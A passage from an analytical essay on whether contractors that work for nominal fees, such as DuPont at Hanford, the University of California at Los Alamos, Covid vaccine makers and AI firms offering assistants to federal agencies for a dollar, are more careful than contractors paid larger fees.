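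One of the gases was iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. After 60 days of storage, less than one part in 180 remains. Fuel dissolved after only 30 days releases more than thirteen times as much. In 1945, when the Army wanted plutonium for the first bombs as quickly as possible, operators sometimes dissolved fuel after little more than a month.

The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project, a federally funded study, estimated in 1994 that the plant released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, most of it in 1945. (The Three Mile Island accident released about 15 to 20 curies.) The iodine settled on grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The body collects iodine in the thyroid gland, where radiation can cause cancer.

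The largest doses went to young children who drank milk from a family cow near Ringold, a farming area just across the river. The project's middle estimate for such a child was about 235 rad to the thyroid between 1944 and 1951, with a plausible range of about 54 to 870. A chest X-ray gives a small fraction of one rad. The number of people who became ill is less clear. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, which examined about 3,400 people who had lived in the area as children, reported in 2002 that those with higher estimated doses did not have clearly more thyroid disease. Because the doses were so uncertain, the study could have missed a small effect.

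In the memorandum, DuPont and the other signatories called xenon the main radioactive gas they knew of and discussed the risk that gas from the stacks might injure the plant's operators. They did not mention iodine or milk. They failed partly because they lacked knowledge, since even specialists were not yet familiar with how iodine from the stacks could settle on pasture and reach children through milk.

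Ignorance does not excuse the shorter storage time, though, because everyone involved knew that longer storage made the fuel less radioactive. The operators shortened it because the government was in a hurry. DuPont earned nothing by doing so, but a company with an ordinary fixed fee would have earned nothing extra either, and would have faced the same pressure from Groves. After the war, longer storage and better filters reduced the radioactive releases. The plant's neighbours learned about the releases only in 1986, when the government made thousands of pages of old records public.

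Medical staff had similar priorities. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stafford Warren, the Army doctor who headed the project's medical section, put medicine second to "winning the present war". He also presented the section's research programme as a way to strengthen the government's legal position. Protecting workers and preparing for their lawsuits could involve the same measurements, so it is hard to tell from the programme alone which purpose mattered more.

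### Waste tanks

DuPont built 64 underground tanks in 1943 and 1944 to hold the most radioactive liquid from the chemical plants. Most of the tanks had a single lining of ordinary steel inside a concrete shell. DuPont let some of the less radioactive liquid soak into the soil.

The steel tanks could not last as long as the waste, although the memorandum promised "safe and permanent storage". General Electric built more tanks of the same kind until 1964, bringing the total to 149. Leaks became apparent in the 1950s, and the government later concluded that about 67 of the tanks had probably leaked, losing roughly a million gallons.

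DuPont had some excuse during the war, since steel was scarce and nobody knew how long the plant would be needed. It did better at Savannah River in the early 1950s, where it put a steel pan under its first tanks to catch leaks. Its fee was one dollar in both places, but by the 1950s it had more time and more experience, and expected the plant to run for years.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The worst accidents among the no-profit contractors happened in the University of California's laboratory just after the war. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a young physicist, was working alone at night, stacking heavy metal bricks around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, and he was measuring how close it came to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the stack, and the plutonium briefly went critical, giving off a burst of radiation that killed him 25 days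 later.

On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He was lowering a half-shell of beryllium, another reflector, over the metal and using a screwdriver blade to keep it from closing. When the screwdriver slipped, Slotin knocked the shell away and probably saved the seven other people in the room, but he died nine days later. The laboratory then banned doing such experiments by hand and used remotely operated machines instead.

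Both accidents happened after the war was over, so the rush to build a bomb cannot excuse them. Slotin had left out the spacers that would have kept the shell from closing. The laboratory had nine months after Daghlian's accident to change its methods, and it could have adopted its eventual remedy earlier.

DuPont separated its operators from the Hanford reactors with five feet of shielding, while the physicists at Los Alamos handled plutonium assemblies by hand. Neither DuPont nor the University of California, which held the Los Alamos contract, was working for profit. DuPont made explosives, and its engineers expected people to make mistakes and designed the plant to allow for them. The physicists relied more on their own skill. The university had little influence on how they worked, because it left the running of the laboratory to its scientists.

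### The Savannah River incidents

In October 1988 two congressional committees published a DuPont memorandum from 1985 that listed 30 of the most serious incidents at the Savannah River reactors since 1957. In 1960, for example, operators restarting a reactor let its power rise much too quickly. In 1970 a metal rod melted and contaminated a nearby room, and hundreds of workers spent about three months cleaning up. None of the incidents is known to have harmed people outside the plant.

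DuPont worked for one dollar at both Hanford and Savannah River, but its staff responded differently to similar problems. At Hanford in 1944, its engineers stopped to work out the cause of the xenon problem. In August 1988, a Savannah River reactor that had been shut down for a long time failed to start when operators had calculated it would. They kept withdrawing control rods without finding out why, and the power later rose unexpectedly. Investigators blamed the failed start on helium-3, which absorbs neutrons, as xenon does, and had built up while the reactor was idle.

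The 1985 list also shows that DuPont recorded its mistakes and studied them. The company had reported earlier accidents to the government, as the Energy Department admitted in 1988, so it seems to have been reasonably honest with its customer. But neither DuPont nor the government told the public, and for most of those years no outsider could check whether they had learned the right lessons.

### What explains DuPont's care?

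The simplest explanation for much of what DuPont did at Hanford is that it had been making explosives since 1802, and its engineers would have thought about what might blow up even without a one-dollar fee. The company's first powder mills, on a creek near Wilmington, had thick stone walls on three sides and a light one facing the water, so that an explosion would blow outwards. DuPont built the mills well apart for the same reason that it later put its reactors miles apart.

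DuPont ran powder plants for the Ordnance Department at an ordinary fee, and the Department's low injury rate is consistent with this explanation. But that rate also covers many other companies.

Concern for its reputation would explain why DuPont worked hardest to prevent accidents that everyone would notice, and less hard to prevent iodine releases and tank leaks. But contractors that took fees left a similar record. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Union Carbide lost more than 200,000 pounds of mercury into a creek at Oak Ridge, and the public did not learn the extent until 1983. At Rocky Flats, Dow had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969, and it stored thousands of drums of plutonium-contaminated oil outdoors, where many leaked into the soil.

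These comparisons are rough because each plant did different work. Still, contractors with and without fees did most of their damage through slow releases that outsiders could not see. They all worked in secret, and the government had promised to pay for any harm they caused. Those shared conditions explain the releases better than the difference in fees does.

The decision to move the pilot reactor is the hardest to explain in this way, because DuPont gave up two months of testing to protect people who would never have known about the risk. But the move would not have reduced a fixed fee, so DuPont could have made the same choice while earning millions.

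## What happened when the fees rose?

The University of California ran Los Alamos before and after the government began paying it a substantial fee, so the laboratory comes closest to a test of how profit affects a contractor. The fee rose in 1992 and then much more steeply in 2006. Since 2018 a new operator has run the laboratory for a slightly smaller fee.

| Years | Operator | Yearly fee for Los Alamos | Share of budget | Main failures |
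|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–92 | University of California | About $2 million | 0.2% | Poor control of property and secret documents at two of the university's laboratories |
| 1992–2006 | University of California | About $7 million at first | 0.6% | Security lapses, thefts, the 2004 shutdown |
| 2006–18 | Consortium including three companies | About $60 million | 2.7% | Halt in plutonium production, burst waste drum |
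| Since 2018 | Consortium led by nonprofits | $45–51 million | 1.8%, falling to about 1% | Recurring operating errors in the plutonium building |

The first two fees are estimates. The government paid the university one sum for its three laboratories, and the table divides it according to what each laboratory spent.

### A fee for taking risks

The 1992 contracts raised the university's pay for the three laboratories from $13 million to about $30 million a year. According to GAO's *Energy Management* (1994), $14 million of the new total was a new fixed fee. Another $5 million was rent for the land at Berkeley, replacing a token rent. The rest covered overhead and the office that supervised the laboratories.

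The Energy Department justified the fee as payment for financial risk. The university now had to bear some costs that the department judged improper or imprudent. But the government still repaid fines and property losses unless one of nine people (six officers of the Regents and the three laboratory directors) had caused them through bad faith or wilful misconduct. GAO pointed out that other nonprofit contractors, such as the University of Chicago, had accepted the same limited risks without an extra fee.

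The new fee did not depend on how well the university ran the laboratories, so it offered no reward for safety. It did discourage improper spending, because the university had to pay disallowed costs out of the fee and could spend the rest on research.

The university still saw running the laboratories as volunteer work. The 1992 Livermore contract stated that it had managed the laboratory "as a public service to the nation, for no loss or gain". A faculty committee quoted these words in the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy on the University's Relations* (1996) and argued that running weapons laboratories was not a suitable public service for a university. In an earlier ballot, 64 per cent of the 4,791 professors who voted had favoured ending the university's management of the laboratories.

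The department had already tried paying companies to take more risk. Under a 1991 rule, profit-making contractors had to pay for fines, losses and waste caused by their employees' negligence, and they earned higher fees in return. On six contracts that cost more than $3.7 billion in 1992, the companies reported about $1 million of such expenses. The department had paid them $22.8 million in extra fees and spent $2.5 million a year administering the rule.

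The department's inspector general found no measurable benefit from the rule. The small amount that companies reported doesn't prove that the rule failed, since they would also have had little to report if they had become more careful. But the department had not estimated the rule's likely costs and benefits beforehand, so it had no good way to tell whether the rule had worked.

The university's failures after 1992 were much like those before. In 1991 GAO had criticised the university's weak controls over property and classified documents. The new contracts gave the department standard powers over property, purchasing and audits, but in January 2003 the department reported that at least $1.5 million of government property had been lost or stolen at Los Alamos.

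The Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* also describes serious security failures. In 1999 the FBI accused a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, of leaking nuclear secrets to China, though he pleaded guilty only to one count of mishandling data. A university report that year concluded that managers had grown complacent about security as the Cold War ended. In 2000 two hard drives with weapons data went missing and turned up behind a copying machine.

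### Competition came before the larger fee

In April 2003 Spencer Abraham, the Secretary of Energy, announced that he would let others bid to run Los Alamos, citing the university's "systemic management failures". The laboratory had recently fired two investigators it had hired to look into theft and fraud, and had to rehire them after they went public. Eklund and Oakley explain that Congress passed a law the same year requiring competitions for all three of the university's laboratories. The university was still earning less than $10 million a year for Los Alamos, less than 0.5% of the laboratory's $2.2 billion budget.

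In 2003, before it earned any more money, the university put Peter Nanos, a former admiral, in charge of Los Alamos to fix its safety and security. In July 2004 a laser injured a student intern, and two classified disks seemed to be missing. The laboratory shut down for the rest of the year. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.

The closure may have cost the government as much as $370 million, at least 37 times the university's yearly fee. The government paid whether the closure was bad management or too much caution.

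The fee rose because of the competition for the laboratory's contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, said it had raised the fee to attract industrial bidders, according to the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). The laboratory's poor record was therefore one cause of the higher fee.

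### The consortium and the burst drum

The university won the competition by joining with the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms. In June 2006 their new company, Los Alamos National Security, began running Los Alamos for a fee of about $60 million a year. In 2007 a similar consortium took over Livermore, where 30 per cent of the fee was fixed and the rest depended on performance.

The change of operator was less complete than it looked. The university and Bechtel each appointed three of the consortium's six voting governors, but the chair was one of the university's three and could break most ties. The university also nominated the laboratory's director, and most employees moved to the new company. Some of the old security problems continued under the new contract. In October 2006, police searching a trailer for drugs found classified documents that a subcontractor's employee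 had taken home from Los Alamos.

Safety problems also stopped Los Alamos from making plutonium cores for warheads after 2011, according to *New $2.5B contract awarded to manage nuclear weapons lab* (Bryan, 2018).

The worst failure came in February 2014, when a drum from Los Alamos burst in the government's underground nuclear waste repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. A subcontractor had packed the waste with organic cat litter to soak up liquid, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts. The drum leaked radiation, and the repository closed for about three years, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor.

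Los Alamos had been hurrying to remove the waste by June 2014, a deadline it had agreed on with the state after a wildfire. The consortium's fee may have added to the pressure, since much of the fee depended on finishing work the government wanted. But an operator without a fee would have faced the same deadline. DuPont, whose fee was one dollar, had stored fuel for less time at Hanford for a similar reason.

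The government then used the fee to punish the consortium, as McCormack had hoped to do with AT&T in 1949. It paid about $6 million of a possible $63 million for that year. In 2015 it announced that it would not renew the contract, which could have been extended to 2026. The consortium lost the chance to earn nearly $500 million more, assuming fees of $60 million a year.

A contractor with that much to lose has a strong financial reason to prevent accidents. But the people packing the drums worked for a subcontractor and may have known little about the consortium's fee. The threat of losing the fee could protect the repository only if managers checked the subcontractor's work properly.

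### A nonprofit operator with a large fee

Triad National Security took over Los Alamos in November 2018. Its three owners, the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research institute Battelle, are nonprofit organisations, but they did not return to working without a fee. NNSA offered up to $30 million a year in its draft terms, then raised the limit to $50 million after companies objected.

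The contract in NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017) let Triad earn $44.6 million in its first year and $50.8 million in fiscal 2025. A little less than half is fixed, and the rest is an award fee that depends on NNSA's yearly rating of Triad's work. The companies on Triad's team, including the construction firm Fluor, share the money. Because the contract sets the fee in dollars, the fee's share of the laboratory's budget has nearly halved as that budget has grown to roughly $5 billion a year.

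Exchange Monitor reported that the University of California expected about $22.5 million in 2019 from its shares in the Los Alamos and Livermore operators. Adjusted for inflation, this was slightly less than the $14 million it had earned in 1992 as the sole operator of three laboratories. The university planned to spend $10 million on research grants for joint projects between its campuses and the laboratories.

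Triad's results have been mixed. In 2020 it missed its target for trial plutonium cores, partly because of equipment failures, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2020). Robbins (2024), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, rated it "Excellent" overall, at 91 per cent. The rating fell to "Very Good", or 89 per cent, for the year to September 2025, which earned Triad about $25.3 million of the $28.5 million award fee.

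According to NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), Triad finished its first plutonium core for the stockpile almost three months early but faced "increasing challenges" in the plutonium building, including violations of operating rules, equipment malfunctions and unplanned events.

Those problems cost Triad little. NNSA considered them under a nuclear weapons goal worth almost $10 million and awarded 90 per cent of the money, so Triad lost about $1 million for all its shortcomings on that goal. A separate goal covering nuclear safety, waste and other support work was worth $4.3 million, of which Triad lost about $640,000. The award fee gave Triad more reason to deliver weapons on time than to improve its safety record.

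The ratings are also imperfect evidence of the laboratory's safety, because NNSA both sets the production targets and grades the results. NNSA has already extended Triad's contract to October 2028, according to GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*.

### Savannah River and Sandia

At Savannah River, Westinghouse earned $32.8 million in fiscal 1994, about 2 per cent of its costs, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1995). DuPont had done the same job for a fee of one dollar. The two companies' safety records are hard to compare because Westinghouse hardly ran the reactors. All of them had stopped in 1988, and it restarted only one, briefly, in 1992. A leak released tritium into the river in December 1991, while Westinghouse was preparing that reactor for restart.

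The current operator, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, received a "Very Good" rating for 2025, though NNSA criticised its work on a new plutonium plant. The government has invited bids to replace it in 2027, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*.

Martin Marietta, which later became part of Lockheed Martin, replaced AT&T at Sandia in 1993. GAO put the company's fee for fiscal 1994 at $10.6 million, or 0.8 per cent of costs, but the National Research Council wrote that the fee had been about $25 million a year since 1993. GAO's figure is probably more accurate for 1994 because its auditors examined that year's contract records, while the council may have been describing later years.

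The fee at Sandia gave the operator a reason to protect its contract. In 2015 Lockheed Martin's Sandia subsidiary agreed to pay about $4.7 million to settle allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for an extension without competition. AT&T had earned no fee at Sandia, so it had much less reason to lobby for an extension. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the current arrangement, in which a Honeywell subsidiary has run the laboratory since 2017, also under an award-fee contract.

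### What two national reviews concluded

Some scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore told a National Research Council committee that the higher fees would distort their managers' decisions. The committee asked for examples in its meetings and on visits to dozens of scientists and engineers at the three weapons laboratories, but received none. It also found very little in the contracts about how to manage science, and typically no more than 10 per cent of the performance fee depended on the quality of science and engineering. The three laboratory directors persuaded the committee that their main aim was still to serve the public.

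The National Research Council had no evidence that the pursuit of award fees had biased the management of science, but it found that the new contracts had left less money for research. The fees, state taxes and pension contributions together cost on the order of $100 million a year.

The committee's evidence was weaker on bias than on costs. Directors had an obvious reason to deny that money influenced them, and a bias spread over many small decisions might leave no clear examples. The committee was also studying science rather than safety, and it reported a year before the drum burst.

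The committee's comparison with Sandia was more useful. It heard many of the same serious complaints at all three laboratories, even though Sandia's contract had not changed, so the new contracts at the other two were unlikely to be the cause. The committee put more blame on a loss of trust between the government and the laboratories. Staff were spending their time getting approval to buy office supplies or work at home. A panel led by Robert Galvin had complained of micromanagement in a 1995 review for the Energy Department, long before the largest fee increase.

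NNSA officials told the committee that award fees did not significantly motivate the laboratories. If they were right, the government was paying the higher fees mainly to attract bidders and was getting little extra effort in return.

In 2014 a congressional advisory panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, also found that the relationship between the government and its contractors had broken down. It went further by recommending that the government replace award fees with fixed ones and reward good work with the prospect of a longer contract. The panel relied mainly on interviews, site visits and comparisons with better-run government programmes, so its evidence bears more on how award fees affected working relations than on whether they made accidents more or less likely.

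### What the changes can and cannot show

Whenever the government changed the fee at Los Alamos, other things changed too. In 1992 the government also gained stronger powers over property and spending. In 2006 the laboratory got a new operator and new pension terms, and the government could fine the new operator for breaking safety rules. The 1988 law had exempted the university from such fines. The later push to resume making plutonium cores gave workers more opportunities for accidents, regardless of the operator's fee.

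The timing of contractor changes also makes it hard to judge the effect of new terms. The government tends to replace a contractor after an unusually bad period, so some improvement is likely afterwards even if the new terms do nothing. But outsiders learned much more about the laboratories' failures after the late 1980s because disclosure improved, so the later operators may look worse than their predecessors even if they were no less careful.

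These difficulties make it impossible to say how much the higher fees changed safety. But neither a nominal fee nor a large one was enough to ensure care. The university lost track of property and secrets while earning almost nothing, and the consortium, which could earn $60 million a year, let a subcontractor pack a dangerous drum.

The 1992 change is the best test of whether payment displaces a sense of duty, because the same university and most of the same people stayed in charge. Their conduct did not clearly get worse. But the test is weak, because the fee was small and went to the university, so many scientists may not have noticed it.

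The evidence is stronger that the government gained power over the laboratory, though more from competition than from the fee. In 1987 and 1990 the university had resisted changes by threatening to leave. By 2003 Abraham could threaten to replace it, even though its fee was still small. In practice, competition and the fee are hard to separate, because a competition needs bidders, and companies had complained when NNSA offered as much as $30 million a year. A government that wants to pay a nominal fee may have to choose a contractor and persuade it to take the work, as Groves did with DuPont, and accept that the contractor will be hard to replace.

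Livermore's record is another reason to doubt that the fee mattered most. The university ran the laboratory until 2007, and by 2005 its director had a reputation for avoiding the kind of trouble Los Alamos had. A consortium with nearly the same owners as the one at Los Alamos then took over for about $40 million a year, and it kept its contract when the Los Alamos consortium lost its own. Los Alamos did much more work with plutonium and had different local managers, and these differences probably explain more of its record than the size of the fee does.

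## Have modern firms, AI firms among them, served governments without profit?

AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson pledged to sell Covid-19 vaccines at cost during the pandemic. From August 2025, four AI firms charged US federal agencies a dollar or less for their assistants, but they were spending their own money to win customers. None of these firms worked on DuPont's terms, under which the government repaid every cost and owned everything the plant produced.

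### What the vaccine makers promised

Johnson & Johnson announced on 30 March 2020 that it would supply a vaccine without profit "for emergency pandemic use". AstraZeneca made a similar promise a month later, when it agreed to produce the vaccine that Oxford University scientists had designed. It would charge only the costs of production and distribution while the pandemic lasted, and would never make a profit on sales to poorer countries. In July, executives from Pfizer and Moderna told Congress that their companies intended to make a profit.

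Selling at cost is harder to check than working for a one-dollar fee. Under the European Union's contract with AstraZeneca, the estimated cost of 300 million doses was €870 million, or €2.90 each. The EU paid €336 million in advance, which left €1.78 a dose due on delivery. Johnson & Johnson charged the EU $8.50 a dose and the United States $10. Its vaccine initially required one dose and AstraZeneca's required two, but that explains only part of the difference between the companies' prices. Buyers mostly had to trust each company's estimate of its own costs, whereas accountants audited DuPont's overhead and DuPont returned what it had not spent.

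AstraZeneca's estimate may have been too low. In the first three months of 2021 the vaccine reduced the company's earnings by three cents a share, a loss of about $40 million. DuPont would have passed such a loss on to the government.

### Public money and protection from claims

Governments paid for much of the work before they knew whether the vaccines would succeed. The United States promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion in May 2020, in return for at least 300 million doses. It gave Johnson & Johnson nearly half a billion dollars for development and then about $1 billion for the first 100 million doses. Taxpayers and charities had also funded most of the earlier research at Oxford.

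The companies kept their rights in the vaccines, though. DuPont had given up every patent from Hanford, while AstraZeneca held a licence from Oxford that it could profit from after the pandemic.

Governments also took on most of the risk of injury claims. A 2005 American law let the government shield vaccine makers from lawsuits in an emergency, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Britain and the EU's member states agreed to indemnify AstraZeneca. Ruud Dobber, an AstraZeneca executive, said in July 2020 that the company could not take the risk of side effects that appeared four years later. Groves had worried about similar delayed harm when he thought of the watch-dial painters.

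Pfizer and Moderna received the same American liability protection while selling their vaccines at a profit. Carpenter had suggested that DuPont's refusal of a fee helped to justify its indemnity, but the two vaccine makers did not have to give up profit to be protected. Governments that wanted a vaccine quickly were willing to protect any company that might supply one.

### How the pledges ended

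AstraZeneca had considerable freedom to decide when the pandemic was over. An agreement with a Brazilian manufacturer, which the Financial Times reported in October 2020, allowed AstraZeneca to treat the pandemic as finished from 1 July 2021. The company waited until November 2021, when it said it would start to earn a modest profit on new orders. The World Health Organization did not declare the global emergency over until May 2023.

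Johnson & Johnson's vaccine lost most of its market before the end of the pledge could make much difference. American regulators restricted it in May 2022 because of a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder, and withdrew its authorisation at the company's request in June 2023. AstraZeneca's vaccine caused a similar disorder. The company stopped selling it in 2024, citing a surplus of newer vaccines.

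DuPont's right to leave Hanford depended on the end of the war, a date it could not choose. A pledge that lasts "for the pandemic" is weaker, because the seller may get to decide when the pandemic is over.

### What the companies gained and lost

| Company | Sold at cost during the pandemic? | EU price per dose, late 2020 | Vaccine sales in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Yes, until November 2021 | €1.78 | $3.9 billion |
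| Johnson & Johnson | Yes | $8.50 | $2.4 billion |
| Pfizer | No | €12 | $36.8 billion |
| Moderna | No | $18 | $17.7 billion |

A Belgian minister published these prices by mistake in December 2020. They leave out the EU's advance payments, so they understate the full cost.

Moderna accepted nearly $1 billion of public money to develop its vaccine, its first product on the market, and made a net profit of $12.2 billion in 2021. Pfizer took no American government money for development, although its partner BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government.

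The profits did little immediate harm to either company's reputation. Moderna ranked third and Pfizer seventh in an American survey of corporate reputations in May 2021. But the European Commission sued AstraZeneca for delivering far fewer doses than planned, and in a YouGov poll in March 2021, most respondents in Germany, France and Spain thought its vaccine unsafe. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, did receive a British knighthood in 2022.

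People seem to have judged the companies mainly on whether their vaccines were effective, safe and delivered on time. This is a warning for any company that gives up profit to protect its reputation, as DuPont probably did. DuPont's refusal of profit impressed people partly because its reactors worked.

The pledges did help the public. AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied two billion doses to more than 170 countries by November 2021. Its vaccine was cheap and could be kept in an ordinary refrigerator, and many of those countries would have struggled to buy or store the alternatives.

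There is little sign that working at cost made the companies more careful. Researchers gave some volunteers in AstraZeneca's early trials half a dose because of a measuring problem, which made the results hard to interpret. In March 2021 an independent board overseeing its American trial complained that the company had published outdated figures, and AstraZeneca lowered the vaccine's reported effectiveness from 79 to 76 per cent. Workers at Emergent BioSolutions' factory in Baltimore contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. Emergent was a contractor working for profit, so its two customers' pledges to work at cost gave it no reason to take more care.

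### A dollar for an AI assistant

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced its first token-price AI deal on 6 August 2025. According to GSA (2025), each participating agency could pay $1 to use ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's assistant, for one year. The offer also included training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (OpenAI, 2025) described the price as "essentially no cost".

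Anthropic matched the price six days later for its assistant, Claude. Its offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, and included technical help (GSA, 2025). Google then charged 47 cents an agency for Gemini, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, charged 42 cents for Grok. The xAI offer ran for 18 months, the longest of the four (GSA, 2025).

| Firm | Original price per agency | Original term | Terms in late November 2026 |
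|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | One year | Half the standard price of usage, until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | Up to one year | 40 per cent off usage, until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | Through 2026 | Still $0.47, until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | 18 months | Still $0.42, until March 2027 |

The latest terms come from GSA's price list, *Buy SI*. (The government now calls AI "super intelligence".) Sources disagree about some of the earlier terms. *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, a page from Carahsoft, which resold the offer, gave the end date of Google's price as 30 September 2026, not the end of the year. News reports in 2026 gave Anthropic's price as $1 per user, but GSA had announced it as $1 per agency.

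### Why the dollar was a price and not a fee

OpenAI had to pay for the computing itself, so the dollar it charged was a nominal price, not a "nominal fee" as GSA called it. The more federal employees used ChatGPT, the more OpenAI lost.

The size of the gift is hard to estimate. The government had previously agreed to pay $191 a year for each ChatGPT user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had more than one million government users, some of them in state and local government. At the old price, governments would have paid $191 million a year for a million users. But many agencies would have bought fewer licences or none, so OpenAI probably gave up much less revenue.

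The $10 million that DuPont may have given up at Hanford would be worth nearly $190 million today, close to the upper estimate of $191 million for OpenAI. But OpenAI would have had to pay for its computers out of that money, while DuPont had no costs left to cover.

Unlike DuPont, which wanted no further atomic work, the AI firms accepted a dollar in the hope of keeping the government as a long-term customer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) described both companies as betting that nearly free access would lead to profitable contracts later. They may have had public-spirited motives too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that putting AI in the hands of public servants was one of the best ways to make it work for everyone. But the price is weak evidence of such motives, because a company that hoped only for later sales would have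 made the same offer.

### The rule on buying in

*Subpart 3.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines "buying-in" as offering a price below expected costs while planning to recover the loss later. The seller expects either to raise the contract price after winning, for instance by overcharging for changes, or to receive follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices".

Suppose a firm expects to spend $10 million serving an agency for a year and charges one dollar. If the agency comes to depend on the product, the firm can charge $30 million the next year for a service that costs $15 million. Over the two years, the firm would make a profit of $5 million, and the agency would pay more than it would have paid a competitor charging cost plus a modest margin.

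FAR's *3.501-2 General* (2026) requires the contracting officer to stop a seller that bids low from recovering its losses through changes or follow-on contracts, but it does not ban low bids. The best protection is to agree prices in advance for as much of the programme as possible, through a multiyear contract or options to buy more at a stated price. GSA's 2025 announcements gave no price for the period after the OpenAI and Anthropic offers ended.

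The rule would probably have done little to limit what these firms charged next. It requires officials to stop a seller from recovering losses through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis", meaning contracts for which officials examine what the work costs the seller. The government normally buys commercial software by comparing market prices, so officials may never learn what it costs OpenAI to answer a federal employee's question. It would also be hard to show that a later price was artificially high if private companies were paying more.

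### The case against the offers

Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI tools to agencies, challenged the OpenAI and Anthropic offers within days, and then Google's. It argued that the offers broke the rules on competition and commercial pricing, lacked the required security approvals, and would trap agencies with one supplier. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, had been chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force. Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome because it could hardly compete with a price of one dollar.

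The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, dismissed the OpenAI case in December 2025 without deciding whether any of this was true. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had made the offer by changing the price list in an existing contract with Carahsoft. GAO reviews contract awards but generally not later changes to them. It makes an exception for changes beyond a contract's original scope, but Ask Sage was only one of Carahsoft's suppliers and had no standing to use it. GAO dismissed the case about Anthropic's offer on the same day.

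In *The coming AI reckoning* (2026), Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer whose clients include technology companies and the government, makes the lock-in argument more fully. He compares the offers with the long federal dependence on Microsoft, which the Department of Veterans Affairs agreed in 2025 to pay $930 million a year. He points out that an agency owns the documents it gives an AI system and can move them elsewhere, but it can't move a model that a supplier has adapted to its needs or the automated assistants it has built on that supplier's software. Garland also notes that the cheap offers generally left out the programming interfaces that would have let agencies build tools that could switch between suppliers.

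GSA defends the deals by saying that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said that they had helped his agency to "really prove value". GSA also claims that its AI agreements saved $1.4 billion and gave about 3.5 million federal employees wider access to AI. That is $400 per employee, roughly twice the old yearly price of a ChatGPT licence. Some employees may have had access to several assistants, but the saving is real only if agencies would otherwise have bought them at the normal price. The number of employees is also uncertain. Garland observes that GSA's earlier figure of 3.4 million was somewhat larger than the estimated federal workforce.

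### What agencies paid when the offers ended

OpenAI's dollar price lasted until the end of September 2026, nearly two months longer than first announced. Agencies now pay half the standard rate for each token, the small unit of text in which AI firms measure usage. According to GSA, there is no minimum purchase, and the discount lasts 27 months. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI also waived its usual monthly charge of $15 per user.

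Anthropic's offer ended less smoothly. In February 2026 the company refused to remove restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. GSA removed Claude from its central AI platform but restored it after a judge in California temporarily blocked the ban, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal*. In August the judge ruled that the government must lift the ban on civilian agencies. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, and Anthropic asked it to reconsider, as Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports.

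The one-dollar price had clearly not given Anthropic much protection in Washington, but the dispute did not end its civilian business. The company extended the offer to 31 October and then, like OpenAI, began to charge for usage.

An agency's bill now depends on how much its staff use the tools. At half price, an employee who uses $30 worth of tokens a month at standard rates costs the agency $180 a year, close to the $191 that a ChatGPT licence cost before the promotion. A programmer who uses $1,000 worth a month costs it $6,000 a year. A few heavy users can therefore account for much of the bill, a problem that analysts quoted in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* warned about.

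The new prices only partly bear out the critics' warnings. Agencies lost their nearly free access, and the GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expected federal AI use to slow over the following eight to ten months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. If agencies can cut back when prices rise, they are not yet as dependent as Garland fears. They could also still use Gemini or Grok for less than a dollar. A better test will come when the discounts end around the start of 2029, after agencies have had more than three years to build their work around these products.

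### Testing without payment

AI firms also cooperate with government testing institutes, and neither side buys much from the other. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The announcement mentioned no payment. The institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, worked closely with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute.

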